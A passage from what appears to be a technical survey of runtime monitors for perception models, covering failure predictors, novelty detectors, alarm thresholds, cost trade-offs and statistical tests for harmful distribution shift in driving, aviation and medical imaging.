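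Low numerical precision can make softmax confidence worse at detecting errors. When a network gives many answers probabilities very close to 1, rounding may turn them all into exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. On familiar CIFAR10 images, one classifier's AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.95 with 64-bit numbers to 0.86 with 32-bit and 0.69 with 16-bit. The researchers recommend calculating softmax in high precision or rescaling the scores first.

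Results on medical images were similar. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and breast ultrasounds. All the tests used familiar kinds of images. None of the scores, including ConfidNet and methods known for detecting unfamiliar input, consistently beat softmax confidence at finding errors.

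A more recent study, *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026), reports that a learned predictor does beat softmax confidence. The researchers trained a second network to predict from an image whether a classifier would label it correctly. The classifier was deliberately weak and labelled 64.08% of the CIFAR10 test images correctly. When each method accepted 80% of the images, accuracy on the accepted images was 78.8% for softmax confidence, 80.1% for the learned predictor and 81.1% for the two combined. The last figure is impossible, because even a monitor that rejected only errors could reach at most 64.08/80, or 80.1%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence for learned predictors.

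These findings about confidence do not carry over easily to missed objects, which have no confidence score. Missed objects are the error that most concerns designers of driving monitors, and they cannot use the best score in FD-Shifts to catch them. Their alternative is to train a monitor on the detector's internal features.

### Thresholds and combined errors

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) mixed images of familiar and new classes, and counted it as a mistake to accept either a misclassified familiar image or any image of a new class. Softmax confidence was again hard to beat. On ImageNet, when the new classes resembled the familiar ones, it had the best AURC of any single score, at 24.1% (lower is better), compared with 25.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 30.3% for Max-Logit. When the new classes were very different, softmax confidence had an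 AURC of 9.8%, and the best single score had 9.3%.

The researchers also tested whether thresholds chosen with one kind of unfamiliar input work on another. Using a classifier trained on CIFAR100, they chose thresholds with CIFAR10 as the unfamiliar input, then replaced CIFAR10 with handwritten digits. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of accepted images that the classifier labelled correctly with the share of familiar images that were both accepted by the monitor and labelled correctly.

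| Score | F1 on digits with the original threshold | F1 on digits with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct, a novelty score | 24.9 | 30.3 |

The best confidence threshold was 0.952 in the first test and 0.766 with the digits. The novelty score lost more than confidence did, so setting a threshold in advance is a problem for both kinds of monitor. The experiment covers only one pair of shifts, but it shows why an AUROC comparison can make a monitor look more useful than it would be in a vehicle that must use a fixed threshold.

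### Why a failure predictor can fail along with the detector

A failure predictor is a model trained on a finite set of examples. Ben-David and colleagues' bound applies to it as well as to the perception model, because predicting "error" or "no error" is binary classification. If the predictor's inputs change, low error on the original test frames no longer guarantees low error in use.

In unfamiliar conditions, a monitor's scores may shift relative to its alarm threshold. Suppose a monitor reads a single number from the detector's layers. In daylight, this number is 1.0 when the detector finds everything and 0.6 when it misses something, and the monitor raises an alarm below 0.8. If fog lowers both values by 0.3, to 0.7 and 0.3, the monitor raises an alarm on every frame. If street lighting at night raises both by 0.3, to 1.3 and 0.9, it raises no alarms, even on frames with misses. AUROC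 is still perfect within each condition, so a separate threshold for each would solve the problem. However, the vehicle would need to identify which condition it was in, and engineers would need labelled frames from that condition to set the threshold.

A more serious failure occurs when the same signal means something different in new conditions. On clear days, weak activations may mean that the road is empty and there is nothing to miss, but in dense fog they may mean that the detector can't see the many cars on the road. A monitor trained only on clear days could give the foggy frame a low risk score even though the detector is missing many cars. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the monitor ranks dangerous frames as safe. The risk is realistic because monitors trained on whole frames may rely partly on how busy the street is.

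A monitor that reads the detector's layers also shares some of the detector's blind spots. If glare removes all trace of a pedestrian before the layers the monitor reads, the monitor has to predict the miss from the glare itself. It will have learned to do that only if its training data included glare.

The most useful layers can also differ between datasets, as Keser and Knoll found on KITTI and BDD100K. A monitor moved from one dataset to the other might therefore depend on the wrong features, although they did not test this.

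### Failure predictors on a second driving dataset

Training a failure predictor on one driving dataset and testing it on another directly checks whether it still works with different streets and cameras. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*. Their monitor uses only the camera image and draws a box wherever it predicts that the detector has missed a car. They trained it on KITTI images, using the cars missed by SSD, a detector trained on general photographs.

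On other KITTI images, the monitor found 88% of the missed cars, and 82% of its boxes were correct. Adding its boxes to the detector's own improved average precision by more than 50%. The researchers then tested the combination on 25,655 nuScenes images and 66,056 video game images without retraining the monitor. The detector's F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by 8.22% on nuScenes and 4.84% on the game images.

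The monitor still helped on the new datasets, but apparently much less than on KITTI. The size of the drop is uncertain because the headline KITTI result is a gain in average precision, while the results for the new datasets are gains in F1. The paper also doesn't report the share of missed cars that the monitor found on the new datasets, which would be more useful for judging it as an alarm.

The gain on KITTI may also overstate how well the monitor learned the detector's weaknesses. The monitor has to find a missed car to draw a box around it, so it is effectively a second car detector. Unlike SSD, it had trained on KITTI, which gave it an advantage there. The gain was smaller on nuScenes and in the game, where neither network had trained on the test domain.

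Simpler signals may transfer better. The classifier that Ramanagopal and colleagues trained on video game images also worked on candidate misses in real KITTI images, perhaps because the size and overlap of bounding boxes mean much the same in both.

The same researchers also tested KITTI-trained detectors and monitors on footage from Oxford. All three detectors found fewer objects there. For one detector, the monitor predicted 6,272 errors in overcast images and 5,798 in a similar number of sunny ones. The footage had no labels, so we can't tell from these counts how many of the predicted errors were real or how many real errors the monitor missed.

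The newer monitors that read activations still need this kind of test. *TRIM* covers one detector on nuScenes and leaves other datasets to future work. Keser and Knoll trained and tested separate monitors on KITTI and BDD100K. They reduced the labels in both datasets to the same two classes, vehicles and people, so the existing labels would be enough to test the KITTI detector and its monitor on BDD100K and to compare the monitor with a novelty score on the same frames.

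## Do the two kinds catch different errors, and what does running both cost?

If monitors that read the input and monitors that read the perception model catch different errors, a vehicle could run both. Dario and colleagues tested this on a runway detector, using images taken from a landing aircraft. They ran three monitors on the same images and scored every combination by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

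### Three monitors in series

The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast member of the YOLO family. The researchers trained it on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. All the images are synthetic views generated with Google Earth Studio. Each image passes through three monitors in turn, and any of them can reject it.

The conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the ODD. It uses the aircraft's position and attitude, not the image, and checks that they fall within set limits, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees.

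The input monitor is a novelty detector. It measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

After the detector has drawn its boxes, the internal monitor applies a version of Outside-the-Box to each box's values in the last layer before the output, using ranges recorded only from correct detections. It keeps several sets of ranges because, as *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) points out, a single set rarely fits real data well. Suppose two features are both near 1 for some correct detections and both near 9 for others. A single range from 1 to 9 for each feature would also accept the combination (1, 9), which resembles neither group. The monitor avoids this by dividing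 the correct detections into clusters and recording ranges for each cluster.

Dario and colleagues treat any monitor that reads the model's layers or output as an error monitor, and argue that researchers should judge it by the errors it catches. Many researchers would also call the internal monitor a novelty detector, since it flags unusual features. Those features can come from an unusual image or from the model misreading an ordinary one, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases.

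It is sensible to judge the internal monitor by errors, but it was trained only on correct detections, so it isn't a failure predictor like KGFP or *TRIM*, which were trained on labelled failures. The study therefore compares a novelty detector applied to the image with a simple anomaly test applied to the model's internal state.

### Results on ordinary images

The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the ordinary test images. The last two columns of the table follow from the published scores.

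| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Errors caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 22% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 21% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 38% |
| Conditions + input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 21% |
| Conditions + internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 27% |
| Input + internal | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 26% |
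| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 24% |

The input and internal monitors mostly caught different errors. Per 1,000 images, the input monitor caught 41 errors, the internal monitor caught 40, and together they caught 71. So they had 10 errors in common, while the input monitor alone caught 31 and the internal monitor alone caught 30. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors are complementary.

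But two monitors that raised alarms at random would overlap just as little. The input monitor caught 20% of all errors, so by chance alone it would have caught about 8 of the 40 that the internal monitor caught. A small overlap shows that the monitors are nearly independent, but not that each one contributes useful information.

A better test is to compare a monitor's alarms with random ones, which would be right 20.2% of the time. The internal monitor's alarms are right 38% of the time, while the input monitor's are barely better than random, at 21%. Adding the input monitor to the internal one catches another 31 errors per 1,000 images but rejects another 136 correct outputs, so only 19% of the extra alarms are right. The outputs are wrong for 18% of the images that the internal monitor accepts, so rejecting the same number of those images at random would have worked about as well. All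 three monitors together reject 41% of the images and catch 48% of the errors.

The conditions monitor also did little better than chance, but it is meant to enforce the ODD, so some of the 0.159 reduction in availability it causes is intended.

The input monitor rejected 19% of the ordinary images. If its limits excluded the most extreme 1% of training images at each end of four independent properties, it would reject only about 8% of the training images. The excess probably comes from the new runways, and perhaps from the test images outside the ODD. A monitor of general image properties can raise many alarms about a new place even when the detector works as well there as elsewhere.

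### Images in which the detector finds nothing

The internal monitor has nothing to check when the detector draws no box, and this is common. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct. In 1,000 images, it therefore drew 781 correct boxes and about 118 false ones, and missed 219 runways. At most 118 of the 219 images with missed runways can contain a false box, so at least 101 contain no box.

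These figures are approximate because they are slightly inconsistent with the reported error rate of 20.2%. Each image shows one runway, so missing 21.9% of the runways should make at least 21.9% of the images wrong. With either figure, at least two fifths of the wrong images have no box. If the internal monitor accepts images with no box, it can't catch those errors, however informative the detector's features are.

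In aviation, a landing image inside this ODD should always contain exactly one runway, so a simple rule could catch missed runways by raising an alarm whenever the detector finds none. No such rule works for cars, because the detector can return the same empty list for an empty road and for a road with a pedestrian it missed.

### Results on corrupted images

The researchers then made 15 altered copies of the test set, using five kinds of corruption at three strengths each. They compared only the input and internal monitors, because the corruption did not affect the position data that the conditions monitor uses. The table shows some of the results. "Right" is the share of a monitor's alarms that were for wrong outputs.

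| Images | Detector wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Rejected | Right | Internal monitor: errors caught | Rejected | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, medium | 45% | 99% | 98% | 45% | 28% | 22% | 59% |
| Fog, light | 24% | 37% | 40% | 22% | 21% | 13% | 40% |
| Fog, dense | 29% | 96% | 95% | 30% | 27% | 17% | 47% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 19% | 31% | 16% | 17% | 36% |
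| Noise, light | 32% | 100% | 99.8% | 32% | 12% | 15% | 25% |
| Noise, heavy | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 6% | 13% | 36% |

The input monitor caught far more errors than the internal monitor on most of the corrupted images. Under heavy noise, the internal monitor caught 6% of the errors and the input monitor caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. Under light noise, the input monitor still rejected nearly every image, although the detector was right on 68% of them. In dense fog, it rejected 95% of the images, and the detector was right on 70% of those.

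Within each condition, the input monitor's alarms were right about as often as random alarms, or less often. It recognised most of the bad conditions, but not which images the detector would get wrong in them. Recognising a condition can still be useful if the detector fails often enough in it. Suppose 100 images in every 1,000 have heavy noise and the rest are ordinary. The input monitor would catch 45% of all the errors, and 44% of its alarms would be right. If those 100 images showed dense fog instead, it would catch 31% of the errors, and 24% of its alarms would be right, compared with 21% of random alarms.

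The internal monitor's alarms were better than random in fog and under extra brightness. Under heavy noise they were much worse than random: the detector was wrong on 82% of all images but on only 36% of those the monitor rejected. This suggests the monitor accepts images in which the detector drew no box. If so, it can reject only images in which the detector drew a box, and under heavy noise the detector is probably most likely to get those right.

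Dario and colleagues consider the input monitor's high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are rare. They recommend using it first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the internal monitor for finer judgments about the rest. The argument suits their aircraft, whose ODD excludes fog and rain. The conditions monitor can't enforce that rule because the dataset has no weather information, so the input monitor does so instead. The argument is weaker for a car that people expect to drive through fog. The researchers conclude that, even for aircraft, the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in a safety-critical system.

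The internal monitor's weak results on corrupted images don't show how well a trained failure predictor would have done, though KGFP also lost most of its advantage on shifted images. Fog drawn over a synthetic landscape may affect a detector differently from real fog over a road.

### Other ways to combine the signals

Monitors in series raise an alarm if either one rejects an output. Requiring both to reject it would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. On the ordinary runway images, the input and internal monitors both rejected about 10 wrong outputs and 14 correct ones per 1,000, so requiring both would have missed 95% of the errors.

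*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proposes a related method for models that make predictions from tables of data. One signal confirms that a shift has occurred, and another estimates how much accuracy the model has lost. The method is meant to ignore harmless shifts, which the paper found in datasets on income and hospital readmission. But a monitor that only raises an alarm when it detects a shift can't catch in-distribution errors.

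A weighted sum avoids this problem, because either signal can trigger the alarm if it is strong enough. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that the best rule for rejecting both likely errors and unfamiliar inputs needs two numbers. One is the model's expected error r(x), on the assumption that the input is familiar. The other is g(x), which measures how much more common such an input is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones. In the form given by *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, the monitor rejects an input when

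r(x) + μ·g(x) > λ

Here μ is the weight on unfamiliarity, and λ is the alarm threshold. Suppose μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3. An ordinary frame with r = 0.05 and g = 0.5 scores 0.10, so the monitor accepts it. A familiar but confusing frame with r = 0.40 and g = 0.5 scores 0.45, and an unfamiliar frame with r = 0.10 and g = 3 scores 0.40, so the monitor rejects both.

This rule treats accepting an unfamiliar input as a mistake in itself, which makes more sense for new classes than for fog. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), an earlier attempt to combine the signals, defines out-of-distribution inputs as new classes. If the only goal is to reject errors, the best score is the ratio of how common an input is among the model's correct predictions to how common it is among its wrong ones, as derived in *Know When to Abstain* (2025). Among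 all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest errors. With this score, unfamiliarity matters only to the extent that it makes errors more likely.

Nobody knows the true ratio for a real perception model, and estimating it requires evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Franc and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably learn the best combined rule from familiar data alone. Their method also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which a fleet of vehicles could collect by recording its camera footage.

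### Turning novelty scores into error estimates

Engineers can also use novelty scores to predict how wrong the output is. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) showed in *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction* that the best alarm threshold for one type and strength of shift doesn't necessarily suit another. But they found that the scores behind several popular novelty detectors were often fairly strongly related to the network's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

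They therefore trained a generalized linear model to predict the loss from these scores. The model multiplies each score by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a prediction. They created training data by artificially altering images, which usually requires no new labels because the original ones remain valid when an image becomes blurred or darker. They then tested the model on natural shifts, such as images from different sources.

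On the medical task of outlining polyps (small growths) in images of the bowel, the predicted loss was off by 5% on average, equivalent to an error of about 0.03 in IoU. If the minimum acceptable IoU is 0.5, an error that small would rarely matter for an image with a true IoU of 0.9, but it could change the decision for an image at 0.51.

The method builds a performance monitor from a novelty detector's measurements, so the choice between the two schools is partly a choice of how to use the same scores. It predicts a low loss for a harmless shift if the scores distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. The runway results show that they may not. The input monitor rejected nearly all images in both dense fog and heavy noise, although the runway detector's error rate was 29% in one and 82% in the other. A pass-or-fail result can't separate these cases. The four underlying measurements might,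 but the study didn't test this.

### When an alarm is worth its cost

Even an accurate estimate of error leaves open when to raise an alarm. Let p be the probability that relying on the output will cause harm, H the cost of that harm and F the cost of the fallback. If the fallback prevents the harm, an alarm is worthwhile when

p·H > F, or equivalently p > F/H

*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) gives illustrative costs for the polyp task, based largely on US medical prices. When the monitor raises an alarm, a clinician examines the image.

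| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | $635 | $6,735 |
| Alarm | $1,955 | $1,905 |

An alarm saves $4,830 if the output is wrong and wastes $1,320 if it is correct. If p is the probability that the output is wrong, the monitor should raise an alarm when 4,830p > 1,320(1 − p), or when p is above about 21%. For an image with a 30% chance of error, the expected saving is $1,449 and the expected waste is $924, so the monitor should raise an alarm. At a 10% chance, the expected saving is only $483 and the expected waste is $1,188, so it should not raise one.

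With these costs, novelty detection works well. The network was wrong on 13% of familiar test images, below the break-even point, and on 26%, 29% and 67% of the images in three collections from elsewhere, all above it. A perfect novelty detector would therefore flag the right groups of images, although many of its individual alarms would be unnecessary. In the researchers' simulations with real, imperfect detectors, the system with a monitor cost less than having a clinician examine every image until about 90% of the images were shifted, compared with about 40% without a monitor.

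For a vehicle, p depends on more than whether the output is wrong, because most perception errors don't cause a crash. As an invented example, suppose a frame has a 10% chance of being wrong, one wrong frame in 10,000 leads to a collision, and a collision costs $1 million. Ignoring the frame's warning signs then has an expected cost of $10. Slowing down for a few seconds might cost 10 cents, so it is worthwhile. Stopping on a motorway might carry a 1 in 20,000 chance of an equally costly rear-end collision, and that expected cost of $50 is more than the $10 stopping could save. A vehicle may therefore need a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping.

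The rule can also be used to decide whether to run both monitors. If each wrong output causes a loss H and each alarm causes a loss F by triggering the fallback, a monitor is worth running when the share of its alarms that are right exceeds F/H. On the ordinary runway images, the internal monitor meets this test as long as F is less than 38% of H. Adding the input monitor is worthwhile only when F is below about 19% of H, and below 18% it would be better still to reject every image and not use the detector at all. To be worth adding, the input monitor has to help in conditions like heavy noise, so its value depends on how often the aircraft meets them.

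### Setting a threshold for unknown threats

To apply the cost rule, engineers must convert a monitor's score into a probability, or at least find the score at which alarms become worthwhile. They can do this with labelled frames from expected conditions, but a monitor should also protect against unexpected ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* measured how much not knowing the conditions in advance matters for image classifiers.

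The experiment resembles Guérin and colleagues' test of novelty detection, with the same three image collections, two networks for each, and nine kinds of shifted images as threats. Four scores (softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box) gave 24 monitors and 216 pairings of monitor and threat. For each pairing, the researchers chose the threshold using four different sets of images:

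- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats.

They then measured how well each threshold separated wrong outputs from correct ones on a fresh mixture of familiar images and the tested threat.

Their initial method chose the threshold with the highest F1, which here combines the monitor's precision and recall. In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a monitor that rejected every test image. The reason is easy to see from an example. If 60% of the images used to choose the threshold are errors, rejecting everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75, which may beat any more selective threshold. The researchers tried two remedies. One was to balance the numbers of right and wrong outputs before calculating F1. The other was to use the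 g-mean:

g-mean = √(recall × share of correct outputs accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything accepts no correct outputs, so its g-mean is 0. One that catches 90% of errors and accepts 60% of correct outputs has a g-mean of 0.73. Compared with the g-mean, balanced F1 generally produced monitors that caught more errors but rejected more correct outputs.

Thresholds worked best when the researchers chose them using familiar images and examples of the tested threat. Adding examples of the other eight threats made the results worse. With those eight included, adding the tested threat made no significant difference, probably because the others outnumbered it. When the threat was unknown, choosing thresholds with familiar images alone and the g-mean worked best. This also gave a better balance than the common practice of accepting 95% of correct outputs, which KGFP used.

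The poor results from adding other threats are surprising, because variety in training data usually helps. The researchers suggest that mixing unrelated threats spreads out the scores of both correct and wrong outputs, so the best threshold for the mixture moves away from the best one for any single threat. They leave open whether a narrower mixture would help, such as several kinds of bad weather for a monitor that will face a new kind of bad weather.

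The g-mean gives equal weight to the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted, however harmful a missed error or a false alarm is. A team that knows how harmful each is could instead choose the threshold with the least total harm on its labelled frames, but it would still need frames from the right conditions.

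## Can a monitor tell whether perception has got worse over a stretch of driving?

The monitors described so far check whether the detector's output on a single frame is reliable. An operator may also want to know whether the detector has become less accurate over the last minute or on a new route. This can be easier to determine, because a monitor can estimate how many outputs are wrong without identifying which ones.

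### Why an average is easier to estimate

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images, each with a confidence of 0.9, and labels with that confidence are right 90% of the time. About 100 labels will be wrong, and if the errors are independent, the number will be between 81 and 119 in about 95% of such batches. But every image has the same score, so the scores can't distinguish the wrong labels from the right ones, and the AUROC for that task is 0.5.

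Accuracy can also fall clearly over a stretch of driving when none of the frames is out-of-distribution. For example, a detector might be wrong on 2% of frames from quiet streets and 10% of frames from busy ones. If the car moves from a district where 20% of frames are busy to one where 80% are, the detector's error rate rises from 3.6% to 8.4%, even though every frame is in-distribution and the detector is no worse on either kind of street.

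Engineers could estimate the 8.4% without labelling any new frames. Busy frames have become four times as common and quiet ones a quarter as common, so the engineers can weight their old labelled busy frames by 4 and the quiet ones by 0.25, then recalculate the error rate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this method, importance weighting, which needs labelled examples of every kind of frame the car meets and assumes that the right answer for a given input has not changed.

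### Predicting average precision

Early performance monitors for driving learned to predict mean average precision (mAP). Rahman's per-frame monitor flags frames with low mAP, using the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the detector's last layer. In one experiment, the detector and monitor were trained on one driving dataset and run on another, a test that newer activation-based monitors still lack.

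The table gives the AUROC for the larger of two detectors. The last column is based on one of the paper's baselines, a count of the detector's confident boxes. The paper treated a high count as a warning, on the assumption that crowded scenes are harder, but this did worse than chance. The column uses the opposite rule, with a low count as the warning.

| Trained on | Tested on | Trained monitor | Few boxes as a warning |
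|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.59 | 0.55 |

On KITTI, counting boxes worked better than the trained monitor, possibly because a single miss lowers mAP much more when there are few objects in the frame. On BDD100K, the trained monitor had clearly learned more than the box count. A monitor trained on KITTI still worked on BDD100K, but one trained on BDD100K did little better than chance on KITTI.

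That last monitor still caught 81% of the frames with low mAP, which counts as a success in the paper. But its AUROC was 0.59, so by the bound used earlier for LFA, it probably also rejected at least 64% of the good frames.

A frame's mAP can change sharply when the camera moves slightly, so per-frame alarms may flicker. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, predicted mAP over a sliding window of ten frames instead. *TRIM* also reads successive frames, but uses them to judge the current one. The window monitor works as follows:

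1. Engineers train a detector on one driving dataset, then run it on video from a second dataset and calculate its mAP for each window.
2. For every frame, the monitor averages the channels in each of several detector layers, which leaves one grid of numbers per layer. It stacks the ten grids from each layer.
3. A second network combines the stacks, from the earliest layer to the last, and predicts which of five bands the window's mAP falls into. Each band is 0.2 wide.
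4. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted mAP is below 0.4.

The researchers tested the monitor on a third dataset, using different combinations of KITTI, BDD100K and a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. With Faster R-CNN, one of two detectors, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93. A baseline that used only the last layer scored between 0.56 and 0.64, and one that used the size, overlap and confidence of the boxes scored between 0.53 and 0.65. The monitor took 3.3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 28 for the detector.

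These results are impressive for a monitor tested on an unfamiliar dataset, but some of the figures can't be right. In one test, the monitor reportedly caught 95% of the bad windows with a false-alarm rate of 6.4%. Its AUROC must therefore be at least 0.95 × (1 − 0.064) = 0.889, but the paper gives 0.873. The box baseline's figures are also the same for both detectors, except that two rows are swapped, which suggests a copying error.

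Averaging over classes can hide dangerous misses, as it can with single frames. The detector had two classes, vehicles and pedestrians. If it found every vehicle perfectly and missed every pedestrian for the whole window, its mAP would be 0.5, and even a perfect monitor would raise no alarm.

### Newer ways to estimate accuracy

More recent methods estimate a detector's accuracy on a whole set of unlabelled images. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the many overlapping candidate boxes that a detector produces before it keeps the best one for each object. If a confident final box is surrounded by other confident candidates, the detection is probably right. If an unconfident final box closely matches its candidates, the detector has probably placed them all where there is no object. The method averages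 a score for each pattern over the images and converts the two averages into an mAP estimate with a fitted linear formula.

The researchers fitted the formula on altered copies of several datasets and tested it on a dataset they had left out, using sets of 250 images. For vehicles, the typical error was 4.6 mAP points. The next-best method, from *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024), measures how much the boxes move when some of the detector's features are randomly switched off, and it was off by 6.9 points. For pedestrians, the new method was off by 3.6 points. With errors of this size, an operator could notice a fall from 35 to 20 points but not a fall from 35 to 32. The errors also grew as the images became more corrupted, which is when an operator would most need the estimate.

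Another approach checks whether a detector draws the same boxes on several altered copies of an image. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this to judge which of two detectors does better on an image. On KITTI, the score agreed with the true labels 95% of the time, but only after near-ties between the detectors were excluded, which left 36% of the images. When 67% were kept, agreement fell to 75%.

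Missed objects are a particular difficulty for this method. In the researchers' simplified model, an image contains one object, and the detector finds it in each copy with probability p. The chance that two copies agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.82 when p = 0.9, but also when p = 0.1, because a detector that nearly always misses the object is consistent too. The actual score avoids rewarding such misses by giving a pair of copies zero if neither has a box. But an empty road also scores zero, so the score can't distinguish it from a road with a pedestrian the detector missed in every copy.

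*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that performance estimates based on a detector's average confidence tend to be too optimistic when conditions change, because its confidence stays high as its errors increase. The paper's alternative compares the mix of classes in the detector's output with the mix in its training labels, and it outperformed the methods it was compared with on measured radar data. But the true mix changes constantly as a vehicle drives. If a car leaves a motorway for a shopping street, even a perfect detector will detect more pedestrians, and this method could wrongly report a loss of accuracy.

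### Testing for harmful shift

An estimate of accuracy can fall by chance, so an operator needs a rule for deciding when the fall is real and large enough to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if

R_use > R_base + ε

R_base is the model's risk, such as its error rate, in the conditions where engineers tested it. R_use is its risk in use, and ε is the increase in risk that the operator will tolerate. If ε is 5 percentage points, a shift that raises the error rate from 10% to 12% is benign, even if the images look strange.

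Their test requires true labels for at least some of the inputs met in use, although the labels can arrive late. It has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled baseline data, and add a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound, U.
2. Each time new labels arrive from use, calculate the average error rate so far and subtract a margin to get a lower bound, L.
3. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε.

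The margin in the second step has to hold at all times simultaneously. An ordinary statistical margin is valid for a single check scheduled in advance, but a monitor that checks after every frame gives the margin many chances to fail. Podkopaev and Ramdas use wider margins that stay valid under continuous checking. If the average risk never exceeds the tolerated level, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses.

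The test raised no alarm for many visible shifts. One experiment added fog of three strengths to small photographs and monitored a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels. Only the heaviest fog consistently made the set omit the right label more often than the tolerance allowed. With handwritten digits, the only consistently harmful change was moving the digit within the image, which looks to a person like the mildest of the changes.

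The test takes much longer to detect a small loss in performance than a large one. Suppose a detector is wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled baseline frames, ε is 5 points and δ is 5%. With a standard margin (Hoeffding's inequality), U is 14.3%, so L has to exceed 19.3%. For a single check, this takes about 160 labelled frames if the error rate in use is 30%, and about 6,300 if it is 21%. Repeated checks need a wider margin, and therefore more frames.

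A long period with few errors can delay the alarm further, because the test averages over everything since it started. After 10,000 frames with a 10% error rate, the error rate would have to stay at 30% for more than 3,300 frames before the overall average passed 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm. At ten frames a second, δ would have to be 1 in 36,000 to guarantee an average of at least an hour, which makes each test slower to respond.

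*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human labels needed by having a second model label the rest of the data. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the perception model has an error rate of 8% on 10,000 frames. On 200 frames that people have also labelled, the second model's labels imply 9%, but the true rate is 15%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (15% − 9%) = 14%. On average, this correction removes the bias however poor the second model's labels are, though poor labels make the estimate less precise. The paper tests the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, but not on driving.

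### Testing without labels

A vehicle rarely gets true labels while driving. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace them with the predictions of a second model, trained to estimate the first model's error. They use labelled data to choose a threshold for the estimated error, so that most inputs above it have high true error, and then monitor the share of inputs above the threshold.

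For example, suppose the second model flags 10% of frames during calibration, of which 8 percentage points are real errors and 2 are false alarms. If it later flags 25% of frames, the test subtracts the 2 points of false alarms to estimate that at least 23% of frames are wrong, before allowing for sampling error. This is valid only if the false alarms have not increased. Amoukou and colleagues state this assumption and found only small violations of it in realistic settings.

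That assumption is doubtful for a perception monitor, because new conditions can move a failure predictor's scores relative to its threshold. If the predictor then flagged many frames the detector got right, the test would report a harmful shift that had not occurred. If the scores moved the other way, the test might miss an increase in errors, and its guarantee covers only false alarms.

The main experiment on natural shifts used US census data. Models trained to predict income in one state in 2014 were applied to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came 427 observations after the shift began. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

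Disagreement between models is another substitute for labels. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a classifier whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. On batches of familiar data, they record how often the most dissenting version disagrees with the average prediction. The monitor later raises an alarm if disagreement on a new batch is higher than in, say, 95% of the familiar batches. The method has guarantees under certain assumptions about the shift. But Zang and colleagues point out that even separately trained detectors may make the same mistakes if they share training data and design. The versions in this method could likewise all miss the same pedestrian, and the monitor would then find no disagreement.

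### Finding out what kind of shift has occurred

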